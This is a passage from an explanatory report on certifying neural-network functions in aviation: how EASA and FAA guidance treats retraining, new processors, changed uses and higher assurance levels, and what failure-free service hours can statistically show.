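For a new processor, EASA similarly lets the developer reuse evidence about data and training but requires new evidence about implementation. Its list of changes has no separate entry for routine retraining. The closest guidance covers adapting a trained model with additional data. In that case, nearly all the data, training and implementation objectives apply again.

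For the retrained network, the company would recalculate a sample of the new labels and keep some of the new flights out of training. It would compare the old and new versions case by case, with separate results for each weight band, and then repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer.

The company could run the same 100,000 cases on the old and new processors. If 50 suggestions differ, engineers need to examine each one. Differences of one altitude step near a rounding boundary may be harmless, while a cluster at low aircraft weights would suggest a conversion fault. The company also has to measure response time and memory use again. If the new processor needs the model's weights in a more compact format, the weights change, so the company has to repeat the accuracy tests too.

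A new version of the training software can matter as much as new data. If the developer uses it to rebuild the network, EASA allows credit for the earlier work on the operational design domain and the data, but the training and implementation objectives apply again.

### When the use changes

A function's use can change while its software stays the same. EASA gives the example of a function approved for one airport that a company wants to use at another. The developer then needs data and tests for the new conditions. In another example, a company takes a network that detects aircraft and uses it to detect drones. This is a new application, and practically all the objectives apply again.

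Connecting the altitude network to the autopilot would also be a new application. The original classification was minor because pilots decided whether to follow each suggestion. They also checked for other traffic and asked the controller for permission to climb. The network has no information about traffic or clearances, so a connected autopilot could follow a suggestion that meets the fuel target and climb towards another aircraft. The old test results would still be true, but they measured only fuel use. Since the FAA rates autopilot malfunctions on small aeroplanes as major or worse, Level D would probably no longer be enough.

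EASA calls for an impact assessment before a developer reuses a trained model. The assessment compares the old and new uses, including the intended behaviour, operational design domain, required performance and development level. A simple addition would be to list every person and system that receives the output, and to compare this list with the original hazard assessment whenever someone proposes a change. An engineer connecting the autopilot would then see that the autopilot was not on the list. If a function gains a recipient or loses a human check, it should go back for a new hazard assessment before design work begins.

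This check catches only changes that someone submits for review. Without changing the equipment, an airline could train its pilots to accept every suggestion. This might show up in the recorded data. If pilots accept 99.9% of suggestions within two seconds, they are not consulting their performance tables. EASA distinguishes acceptable reliance from overreliance by whether users can still oversee the system.

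The same question applies to more ambitious advisers. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". A developer could test such a claim in service by recording how often crews reject the system's preferred option, especially when that option is poor.

### Raising the same component to Level C

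If a new use requires Level C, EASA allows the developer to reuse Level D evidence that already satisfies the Level C objectives, identify what is missing, and produce some of it by reverse engineering. Some evidence cannot be reconstructed, however. If the developer did not record who labelled the images or which flights they came from, it may have to collect and label a new set. A developer that hopes to move to a higher level should therefore keep better data records than Level D requires.

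### What low-level experience can support

The FAA hopes that experience with low-criticality functions will help developers and authorities prepare for more critical ones, and some of it should carry over. Developers can practise checking labels, measuring data coverage and comparing a trained model with the installed version. Authorities can learn which records to request and which explanations to question. Both can learn about common faults, such as mixed-up units, near-duplicates shared between the training and test data, and confident answers to unfamiliar inputs. These faults come from how people build networks, so they are likely to recur in more critical functions.

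It is harder to show that a method works well enough for a higher level. Suppose a method has to keep dangerous errors below one in 10 million hours, and ten low-criticality products that use it each fly 100,000 hours, or one million in total. If the method is 100 times too weak, about ten errors should occur. If it is ten times too weak, about one should occur, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Low-criticality service can therefore expose a very poor method, but an error-free record would not show that a method is good enough for the higher level. Crews may also fail to notice or report errors that have little effect, which makes a weak method look better than it is.

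Working on the easiest functions also leaves some methods untried. Developers learn little about labelling images or describing everything a camera might see from building a network that imitates a calculation. The FAA lists scaling from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones as a subject for further research. In July 2024, it thought that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years with focused research. A year later, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the joint standards committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for Levels A and B.

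A measured failure rate carries over least of all, because it describes one version of one function in the conditions where people used it.

### 100,000 hours without a failure

Suppose 100 airliners use the altitude adviser for ten hours a day. After 100 days, they have flown 100,000 hours with it, and the display has never shown an altitude above the maximum for the aircraft's weight. If showing such an altitude counts as a failure, the zero-failure limit puts the failure rate below about one in 33,000 hours, at 95% confidence. This is far below the reference figure for minor failure conditions on large aeroplanes, but showing the figure for major ones would take three times as many failure-free hours.

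Even this result depends on several details:

- The recorder must detect every failure, including those that pilots did not notice.
- The software must have stayed the same. If five versions each flew 20,000 hours, the limit for each is only about one in 6,700.
- The result applies to the complete adviser, including the conventional program that hides excessive altitudes. If that program hid 40 of them, the network alone produced one every 2,500 hours.

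Suppose the same company develops a landing aid, in which a camera network tells the autopilot where the aircraft is relative to the runway. The adviser's hours include no attempts at this task, so *n* = 0 in the zero-failure formula and every failure rate from 0 to 100% remains possible. If the two products share a processor and some code, the adviser's record is evidence only for those parts, and it is weak evidence because the adviser runs once an hour while the landing aid might process ten images a second.

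Even if the landing aid had flown all the hours itself, it would need 30,000 times as many for use on a large aeroplane where its failure could be catastrophic.

The company could get more relevant evidence by first installing the landing aid in a harmless role. The network would estimate the aircraft's position on every approach and record the result, while another system or the pilot flew the aircraft. With two-hour flights, 100,000 flight hours would include 50,000 landings. If the network made no serious error, its failure rate would be below about one in 17,000 landings. This would be direct evidence about the right function in the right conditions, but far too little to support a use in which failure could be catastrophic. The trial would also not show how the network performs when it is in control, because its small errors could then steer the aircraft to positions it never reached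 during the trial.
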